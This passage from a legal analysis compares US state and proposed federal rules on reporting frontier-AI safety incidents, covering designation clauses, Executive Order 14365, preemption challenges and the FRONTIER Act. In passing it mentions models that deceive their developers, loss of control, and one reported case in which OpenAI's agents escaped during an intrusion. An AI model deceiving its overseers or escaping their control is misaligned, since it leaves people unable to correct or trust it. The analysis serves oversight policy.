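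A federal rule could cover the same four kinds of incident as the state laws, include the 24-hour alert and require a report within seven days of learning the facts. In the March example, the developer learns of the injury on Wednesday 3 March, so its federal report would be due on 10 March, eight days before California's deadline and four days after New York's.

Cal OES could easily designate this rule, since its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days. California's legislature also seems to have accepted slower reporting than New York's did. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, had a 72-hour deadline, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this among the provisions that SB 53 left out.

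A seven-day federal rule would probably not qualify in New York, because seven days is 168 hours, more than twice the state's 72-hour limit. The word "substantially" leaves room for some difference, and DIGIT might reasonably accept a federal deadline of 80 hours. But in the RAISE Act's findings, the legislature calls timely reporting "essential" so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". Lawmakers also kept the 72-hour limit when they rewrote the Act to follow California's law closely, so they evidently thought the difference mattered.

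The developer would then file one federal report that also satisfied California and a separate report to New York, which would be due first. This would save one filing, but the developer would still have to do all the weekend work. It would also have less time in California, where sending the federal report on 12 March would violate state law even though the ordinary state deadline was six days later.

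#### A federal rule without a 24-hour alert

Both states include the 24-hour alert in the requirements that a federal standard must match. Suppose a federal rule requires a report on every incident within 72 hours but has no faster procedure when lives are in danger. A developer could argue that the rule is still substantially equivalent to California's, because its deadline for ordinary reports is 12 days shorter and emergencies are rare.

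A faster report is difficult to treat as a substitute for alerting law enforcement, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw the alert and the report as separate duties. The committee explained that law enforcement could respond quickly in ways that Cal OES might not be able to, for example if a developer detects that its model has helped to make a bioweapon. It added that the developer would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES after alerting law enforcement.

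Designating the rule could also remove the alert duty. California deems a developer compliant with the whole section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so a developer that met every requirement of a federal rule with no alert could claim to have satisfied the state alert duty too. Cal OES might answer that "to the extent" preserves any state duty the federal rule does not cover, but that phrase refers to how fully the developer meets the federal standard rather than to what the standard covers.

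A state should refuse to designate such a rule because the delay could lead to deaths. A state that wants to accept the federal deadline can ask the federal agency to add an alert first.

The table applies the same reasoning to other invented federal rules. Each rule matches the state laws except where the table describes a difference.

| Invented federal rule | Could California designate it? | Could New York designate it? |
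|---|---|---|
| Report within 7 days of learning the facts | Yes | Probably not, because it allows more than twice as long |
| Report within 72 hours of a formal determination | Probably, unless developers could postpone the determination for weeks | Probably not, because the clock could start much later than under New York's rule |
| Report within 72 hours, with no emergency alert | Probably not | Probably not |
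| Report within 72 hours, but only if someone dies or is injured | Probably not, because it omits harmless deception and purely financial disasters | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Report every incident within 24 hours to an agency that can respond to emergencies | Yes | Yes |

A regulator also can't easily combine several incomplete federal rules. Both laws allow it to designate "one or more" documents, but each document has to meet all the conditions. A federal rule on cyberattacks and another on weapons might together cover most critical safety incidents, but neither would qualify.

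### Real federal candidates

None of the existing federal arrangements is a good match, mainly because none requires developers to report the full range of critical safety incidents.

#### CAISI's agreements and guidance

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that evaluates frontier models. According to CSIS, it agreed in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements probably have the right purpose, since CAISI tests for capabilities that threaten national security. But an agreement with a company is not a law, a regulation or, on an ordinary reading, a guidance document. An agreement to test a model before release also does not set a deadline for reporting an accident after release.

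President Trump's June 2026 executive order has the same gap. CSIS describes a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government early access to their models. A developer could take part fully and still have no federal duty to report a theft or a loss of control.

CAISI could address this gap by publishing guidance on incident reporting. The guidance would need to match the states' definition of a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour rule and the 24-hour alert. It could be voluntary, because both states accept guidance documents. If both states then designated it, developers could use one federal standard in both without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

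Relying on CAISI this way would carry some risk, because it could rewrite or withdraw its guidance much more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The states would have to check after each change whether the guidance was still strict enough.

#### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These concern how a company supervises itself, and none sets a deadline for reporting an incident to the government.

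An accord between a president and several companies is also probably not a "guidance document". A federal agency could turn its terms into formal guidance, but would have to add a reporting standard before either state could designate that guidance. The accord's being voluntary would not disqualify it.

#### The federal cyber-incident rule

The closest federal match may be CISA's unfinished rule under CIRCIA, the cyber-incident law. Its 72-hour deadline is almost the same as New York's, but neither California nor New York can designate the rule as a final regulation until CISA finishes it.

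Even then, the rule's scope will be a problem. A model that deceives its developer, or kills someone after the developer loses control of it, may not cause a reportable cyber incident. The rule also aims to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, while the states require the federal document to be intended to address catastrophic risk as their AI laws define it. A state could argue that preventing major cyberattacks is part of addressing catastrophic risk, but the rule would still leave out some incidents that the state laws cover.

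Several bills in Congress could supply a standard designed for AI incidents, though some of them would also override the state laws.

### OpenAI's proposal and the origin of the clause

OpenAI asked California for a much broader arrangement a few weeks before the legislature passed SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The next day OpenAI (2025) published a summary that named CAISI as an example of such an agency. OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working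 with CAISI.

OpenAI had previously made a similar proposal, asking the Trump administration for relief from state rules in return for working with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. In an interview quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*, Lehane said companies that worked with the institute should not "have to go through the state stuff".

| | OpenAI's proposal | Clause in SB 53 |
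|---|---|---|
| Acceptable standards | The EU Code or a parallel framework, or an agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that Cal OES has designated |
| What the developer must do | Sign | Meet the standard |
| State duties it replaces | The state's requirements generally | Incident reporting |
| Consequence of breaking the standard | None proposed under state law | A violation of state law |

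#### Whether the letter led to the clause

Given the timing, OpenAI's letter could plausibly have influenced the clause. The chair of the Assembly privacy committee said at a hearing on 11 September that the bill had changed substantially since July (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) says that amendments of 5 September added the new Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, including incident reports to Cal OES. The designation clause gives powers to Cal OES, so its present wording probably dates from those amendments, which came 25 days after the letter.

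The committee's stated reason for the clause was that it "may lay the framework for a national standard" for reporting, and its explanation does not mention OpenAI. Deferring to federal rules was also a common idea at the time. Anthropic supported SB 53 but told the committee that it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state rules, adding that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". The clause fits that position because it lets California act first and accept a federal standard later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom also presented the bill as a response to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed it.

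#### Arguments for and against

OpenAI mainly argued that overlapping rules waste effort. It warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow American companies without making anyone safer, and that Chinese competitors, which were unlikely to obey those laws, would benefit. Lehane added that national bodies can do tests that a state can't, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. Accepting federal agreements would encourage companies to work with the agencies best able to test their models.

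The point about expertise applies well to testing but is weak for incident reports. Cal OES doesn't need classified information to understand a short report about a stolen model and an injured patient. It needs the developer to send the report, which a federal agreement to test models does not require.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic who writes as nomadsvagabonds, called OpenAI's letter an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks the rules that suit it best. The most serious weakness of OpenAI's proposal was that a developer could comply by signing a framework without following it. For example, a developer could sign the Code, miss its five-day deadline for reporting a theft and still count as compliant in California. The state would have had to rely on the AI Office to notice and act.

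SB 53 avoids this problem because compliance depends on what the developer does. If a developer opts into a federal standard and then ignores it, California's Attorney General can act even if the federal agency does nothing. But Cal OES may find it hard to tell whether a developer has met the standard when the reports go only to the federal government. New York's copying rule partly solves this, because DIGIT can compare the report's date with the federal deadline.

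The clause is narrow and will disappoint companies that hoped to avoid the state laws altogether, but incident reporting is a sensible place to start because two reports about the same accident contain mostly the same facts. Safety frameworks are harder to substitute. A federal agency might ask a company to describe different risks or keep the document confidential, while the state laws are meant to inform the public as well as officials.

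### Similar rules in the EU and US cyber law

The EU AI Act also lets developers rely on an outside standard, but it handles gaps in the standard more clearly. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators start by assuming it has complied. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". A provider following a standard that covered cybersecurity but not incident reporting would get no presumption for its incident reports.

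California and New York should have used similar words to make clear that the 24-hour alert still applies unless the federal rule contains one.

The EU also allows companies more flexibility, because a company that departs from the standard can still show that it complies in another way. A developer that opts into a designated federal standard in California or New York cannot do this, because failing to meet the federal standard is itself a violation. Developers therefore have a reason to be cautious about opting in, but the rule is easier for the states to enforce because they can avoid a long argument over other ways of complying.

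CIRCIA has an exception that resembles designation more closely. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency within a "substantially similar timeframe". The exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports. It has no effect yet because companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until CISA finishes its rule.

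CIRCIA expressly tests information and timing separately, so extra detail could not make up for a late report. The state laws use one general test, which leaves Cal OES more room to weigh one against the other. CIRCIA also makes sharing the report a condition of the exception, while California lets a developer switch to a federal standard even if Cal OES never receives the report.

The CIRCIA exception does not cover reports to states. If the theft of a model's weights by hackers caused an injury and triggered CIRCIA's reporting duty, the developer would still have to report to CISA even if it had reported to Cal OES and DIGIT. If a new federal AI reporting law was strict enough for both states to designate, and the agency that ran it agreed to share reports with CISA, the developer could meet its duties to all three offices by reporting to that agency and sending DIGIT a copy.

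## Federal executive action and lawsuits against state AI laws

Developers must still meet state reporting deadlines even if the president opposes the laws that set them. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, according to *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen of the order that began the federal campaign against these laws. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, and no court was known to have blocked either. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident now has 15 days to report it to Cal OES under SB 53, and New York's 72-hour rule will take effect on 1 January as planned.

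A large developer could ignore a deadline, wait for the state's Attorney General to sue, and then argue that the law is unconstitutional. If it lost that argument in New York, it could owe up to $1 million for a first violation. It would be safer to sue first, ask for an injunction and keep reporting until a judge grants one.

### What Executive Order 14365 directs

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs federal officials to act against state laws in the meantime. It does not suspend any state law or give AI developers any instructions. Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and it creates no right that a private party can enforce, so a developer could not excuse a late report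 by citing it.

The order singles out only Colorado's law, although Governor Newsom had already signed SB 53 and Governor Hochul was days from signing the RAISE Act. But the order also covers laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information", and opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act could try to apply that description to the two laws' incident-reporting requirements.

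| Instruction | Due | Position in early December 2026 | SB 53 or RAISE Act named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; a wider task force has taken over its work | No known suit against either |
| Commerce Department: publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No published list has come to light | Not as far as is known |
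| Commerce Department: deny some broadband funds to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 | Guidance still missing at the end of September | No known decision about either |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | No known standard | Not as far as is known |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November | The FTC's announcement uses Colorado's law as its example |

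#### The Justice Department's task force

According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo creating the task force listed three grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal.

Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* reported that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because Commerce is expected under the order to first identify laws for it to challenge. However, the task force may challenge any state AI law it considers inconsistent with federal policy without waiting for that list, so the lack of a list does not protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act from a suit.

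In the autumn the Justice Department folded this work into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over advanced AI and criminal cases against people who misuse it. The government can therefore still sue a state, although the task force has many other duties.

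#### Commerce's list and the FCC

The FCC's assignment is the most closely related to incident reporting because, under the order, the FCC is to consider a "reporting and disclosure standard" that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has 90 days from when Commerce publishes the list, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC's deadline.

An FCC standard might leave the state deadlines in place. The FCC regulates communications, and a state could argue that Congress never gave it power over accidents at AI laboratories. If a valid standard required a report within 10 days, a developer could comply with both that standard and New York's 72-hour rule by filing the same report within 72 hours. The FCC would have to show that the shorter state deadline conflicted with federal law, or that Congress had authorised the FCC to displace stricter state rules.

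#### Broadband funding

The order tries to put financial pressure on states through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. As far as federal law allows, states with "onerous" AI laws are to lose their share of the non-deployment funds, which pay for things other than building networks.

The BEAD programme had about $21 billion left after states finished their construction plans. In September, Commerce's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, allowed states to spend some of it on another round of construction but postponed guidance on other uses. That guidance will have to identify the states that lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators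 from both parties were still pressing for the guidance at the end of the month.

If California or New York lost this money, developers would still have to report incidents to that state. The state could repeal its law to recover the funds, but the duty would continue until the repeal took effect.

The order also asks federal agencies to consider attaching a more direct condition to their other discretionary grants. A state with an AI law that the administration opposes could have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. Neither California nor New York is known to have signed one for its frontier AI law. If either state did, the reporting duty would remain in the statute. A developer would need to know who had signed the agreement, whether it bound the Attorney General and whether the state could later penalise the developer for reports missed during the grant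 period.

### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that applies that prohibition to AI outputs.

The FTC's theory assumes that users expect an AI system to give accurate answers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company may deceive users if it intentionally steers answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. A state law that requires this steering would then force the company to break federal law. The FTC argues for implied preemption, meaning that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict, even though Congress never expressly said so.

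The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, asked the FTC to rescind the policy statement. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), EPIC argued that the FTC cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, because lawmaking belongs to Congress. It added that a company that ignores a state's AI law is more likely to deceive consumers than one that follows it. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued in a joint comment that the FTC was exceeding its Section 5 powers and could not override state laws that Congress had left in place.

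The FTC could reasonably answer the first objection by saying that the FTC Act, which Congress passed, overrides the state law and that the statement only explains how. But a court would decide whether the conflict exists and might give the agency's opinion little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a drug's label overrode state injury claims.

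A company may also be able to avoid the conflict by clearly telling users how state law affects its model's answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives. Disclosure would therefore make a company harder to accuse of deceiving users.

None of this gives a developer grounds to skip an incident report. Even a final version of the FTC's statement would leave the 72-hour deadline in place, because telling DIGIT that hackers stole a model's weights doesn't change the model's answers to users.

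### The Colorado lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB24-205, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. These were systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education or healthcare. Developers also had to disclose to the state's Attorney General and others how they evaluated and reduced the risk. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

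Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's Attorney General in federal court on 9 April. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* describes its main claims:

- The law would force xAI to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's view of fairness, and its disclosure rules compelled speech, both in violation of the First Amendment.
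- It regulated conduct outside Colorado, because it applied to any system that affected even one resident.
- Its burdens on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits to the state.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a different argument, based on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported its objection that Colorado required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects but allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

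No court ruled on these arguments before Colorado changed its law. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but before Polis signed it, Proskauer noted that efforts to amend and delay the Act were already under way. The firm advised employers to keep preparing for 30 June in the meantime. Developers facing New York's January deadline should also keep preparing, because a pending lawsuit or bill does not change their duties.

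The challenge to Colorado's law is little help in predicting whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act would survive in court. The federal government's equal-protection claim concerned discrimination, and reporting an incident doesn't require a developer to treat people differently by race or sex. xAI's claims about disclosure and interstate commerce are more relevant, but no judge ruled on them.

### No known suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act

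No lawsuit or injunction against either state law appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI is a state action against a developer, not a challenge to either law. A 29 November Broadband Breakfast article still listed as an open question whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress legislated.

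A suit against the RAISE Act could still be filed in the weeks around 1 January. Developers should check the federal court dockets in California and New York, since a judge can grant emergency relief within days. They should also check the scope of any order. An injunction normally protects only the parties that asked for it, so a victory for one developer might not excuse another. An order against New York officials would also leave California's deadline in place.

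### How a challenge to a reporting deadline would work

#### Conflict preemption

Federal law overrides a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The first kind of conflict is hard to find here. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) noted in October that there was still no single comprehensive federal AI law. A developer that had to report a cyberattack to a federal agency could also report it to DIGIT.

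The federal government would do better to argue obstruction, on the grounds that separate state deadlines divert engineers during an emergency and undermine a national policy of light regulation. These may be good reasons for Congress to act, but the policy comes from an executive order, which does not normally override state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. States could add that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws and has not done so. Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from failed bills, but they would still have to identify a federal law that the state deadline obstructs.

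Federal secrecy law could conflict with California's reporting requirement in a few cases. If a developer discovered an incident during classified testing for a federal agency and federal law prohibited disclosure, it could not lawfully include the classified details in a report to Cal OES. A court could excuse the developer from giving those details but still enforce the deadline, particularly if the developer could give the date and a general description.

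#### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

A challenger would pick an incident with little connection to the state whose law it is challenging, such as an injury in Texas that a California company must report to New York only because it has New York customers. The company could argue that New York is regulating an accident in another state, and that it might have to meet 50 deadlines for one event if every state did the same.

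New York could reply that the Act treats local and out-of-state developers alike, and that a fault that injures someone in Texas may also endanger New Yorkers who use the same model. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would help New York's case. There, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The court said that effects outside a state don't by themselves make a law invalid.

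The company could still ask a court to weigh the burden against the local benefit under the *Pike* test. It would have to show that the burden was clearly excessive, which is difficult when the report can be a few sentences long. The argument would be stronger if many more states adopted different forms and deadlines, but the current laws require much the same facts.

#### Compelled speech in a confidential report

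The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A reporting requirement may violate it even if the reports are kept confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess, in reports for the state, whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Those reports were exempt from public disclosure.

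A developer could build a serious argument on that case, especially for incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The developer must tell the state why an event qualifies, so it may have to write that its own model showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" even if it sincerely disagrees. The report could also be used as evidence against the developer in court, even if the public never reads it.

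California and New York could answer that they are requiring companies to report events, much as governments require employers to report workplace injuries. The reports in *NetChoice* required companies to judge whether other people's speech was harmful, while an incident report describes an event involving the company's own product. Courts also give states more leeway to require factual, uncontroversial information from businesses, but they developed that rule mainly for advertising and might not extend it to reports that aren't made public.

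On balance, the states should be able to defend requiring the date, the plain description and the answer about internal use. The required reasons are more vulnerable, particularly in reports of deception, because they can involve a contested judgement. Even if a developer won on that point, the court could strike down only the requirement to give reasons and leave the 72-hour or 15-day deadline in force for the other three items.

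### Political pressure and orders that suspend a duty

Federal opposition can influence the laws that states pass without suspending any law already in force. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press article published six months after Trump's executive order, that lawmakers had dropped wide-ranging bills and were proposing narrower ones. The order was not the only cause, because governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped many of the earlier bills that they considered too hard on the industry.

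The order has not stopped states from requiring incident reports. New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it rewrote the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois then passed SB 315. Democrats won a majority of governorships in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may make states less willing to give in, but the Justice Department can still sue them.

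A dispute over California's federal broadband grant shows how funding terms could leave AI developers unsure what the state will enforce. Condition 50 of the grant restricts states from enforcing certain rules on internet prices, service terms and net neutrality against providers that receive BEAD money. It does not mention incident reports. Keith (2026) reported in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* that consumer groups asked Newsom to reject about $1.4 billion unless the federal government removed the condition. California accepted the money in November but wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave that letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*.

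If a future grant contained a similar term about AI laws, the state and Commerce could disagree over whether the state had promised not to enforce its reporting deadline. A developer should keep reporting until the state's Attorney General confirms in writing that the state will not enforce the deadline, and should get legal advice even then.

| Event | Must a developer still report to the state? |
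|---|---|
| The president or a federal agency criticises the law | Yes |
| Commerce lists the law as "onerous" | Yes, though the state may lose funding |
| The Justice Department or a company sues the state | Yes, until a court grants relief |
| A court temporarily blocks enforcement | Perhaps not, if the order covers that developer and the reporting duty |
| The state agrees not to enforce the law in return for a grant | Probably, because the duty remains in the statute |
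| The state repeals or amends the duty | Yes, until the change takes effect |

Even a developer protected by an injunction should keep preparing reports, because an appeals court could lift the order. Suppose the developer in the March 2027 example learns of the patient's injury on 3 March, and two days later a judge stops New York from enforcing the RAISE Act against it. If an appeals court reverses that decision on 20 March, the 72 hours will have ended two weeks earlier. The reporting section doesn't provide a new 72-hour period, so the developer could not safely assume it had one. It should have the report ready to send to DIGIT on the day of the reversal. Its deadlines in California, Illinois and the EU would have kept running during the injunction.

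## Bills in Congress that would replace or keep state deadlines

Congress could end the state reporting deadlines by statute, which Executive Order 14365 could not do. The proposals so far differ in how much they leave to the states. Under ceiling preemption, federal law displaces even stricter state rules, so developers follow only the federal rule. Floor preemption lets states keep stricter rules and displaces only weaker ones. Congress could also create a federal reporting duty and leave every state duty in place.

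### The moratorium, the framework and the June draft

The earliest proposal, a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it. Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline was law at the time, but the moratorium could have kept both from taking effect until 2035.

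On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The framework was only a proposal, so it changed no deadlines. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC, a privacy group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal requirements. These include a duty to report critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

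If the preemption clause covered incident reporting, it would only have suspended the state deadlines. If it had taken effect on 1 January 2027, California and New York could have enforced their deadlines again from 1 January 2030, unless Congress renewed the clause.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported objections from industry, civil society and labor groups. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best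 federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

### The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule

Obernolte and Trahan followed up on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party. The bill won over some critics of the June draft. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because of its narrower preemption.

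The table compares the text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with the two state laws.

| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
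| Theft of weights, no injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control, no injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Deception of the developer, no harm | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California |
| Civil penalty for a late report | Large developers only | Large developers only | Any frontier developer, up to $1 million per violation per day |

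The bill has the same deadline as New York's law, but it defines a critical safety incident much more broadly than either state does because it covers stolen weights and loss of control without requiring death or bodily injury. The developer in the March 2027 example would have to report the theft to the federal government by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, two days before its first state reports were due.

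OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this definition, because its agents' escape was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because it could still shut the agents down.

The definition may be too broad because it covers any "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, however minor. If an employee opened a weights file without permission but copied nothing, the developer might have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Congress could exclude trivial cases without bringing back the injury requirement.

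#### Contents, emergencies and access to the reports

The bill lists the same report contents as the state laws, except for the short and plain statement. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, such as a root-cause analysis.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. But the duty to report to Commerce within 72 hours applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on emergencies. A developer could read this to mean that notifying law enforcement replaces the report to Commerce, which would leave Commerce uninformed about the most urgent incidents. The state laws have a similar ambiguity, but the bill's wording gives the developer a stronger argument for that reading.

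The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report incidents, regardless of its spending or revenue. The bill's safety framework and audit requirements would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Franklin praising the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", which is true of the frameworks and audits but not of incident reporting.

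State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the rule. Cal OES and DIGIT would not receive the reports automatically. The bill lets the Under Secretary write the opt-in procedures but sets no deadline, so a state might have to wait for them.

The reports might also be less confidential than they are now. The U.S. House text would require the Under Secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It would exempt outside verifiers' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but only the Act's general exemptions would protect incident reports.

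### Whether "new" obligations include existing ones

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas, including incident reporting. The clause has no expiry date. Its effect on California and New York law depends largely on how "new" is interpreted.

If "new" means later than the federal Act, both states could keep their current deadlines but could not tighten them. California could not shorten its deadline from 15 days to seven, and DIGIT could not use its rulemaking power to require a follow-up report. If "new" means any obligation that a state has added to developers' ordinary legal duties, the Act would preempt both deadlines.

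The sponsors appear to have meant the clause to cover laws already enacted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" state frontier-safety statutes and gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. California and New York had already enacted theirs, so a clause limited to new laws would not affect two of the three. The words "adopt or enforce" also support this reading, though less clearly, because a ban on enforcement would also be useful against a state that passed a new law in defiance of Congress.

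The best argument for the first reading is that the second makes "new" almost meaningless. Every obligation is new when a legislature creates it, so Congress could have left the word out. A sponsor's summary is also weak evidence of what a statute means, and some judges would ignore it.

Under Supreme Court precedent, a court could reasonably read section 9(b) either way. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court said that when a preemption clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily choose the one that displaces less state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it refused to apply any presumption against preemption to an express clause. If Congress passed section 9(b) unchanged, it would be safer for a developer to keep filing state reports until a court ruled, since an unnecessary report is a much smaller burden than a penalty.

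#### What the savings clauses keep

Section 9(c) lists the kinds of state law that the bill would not affect:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI;
- rules on what AI state governments buy and use.

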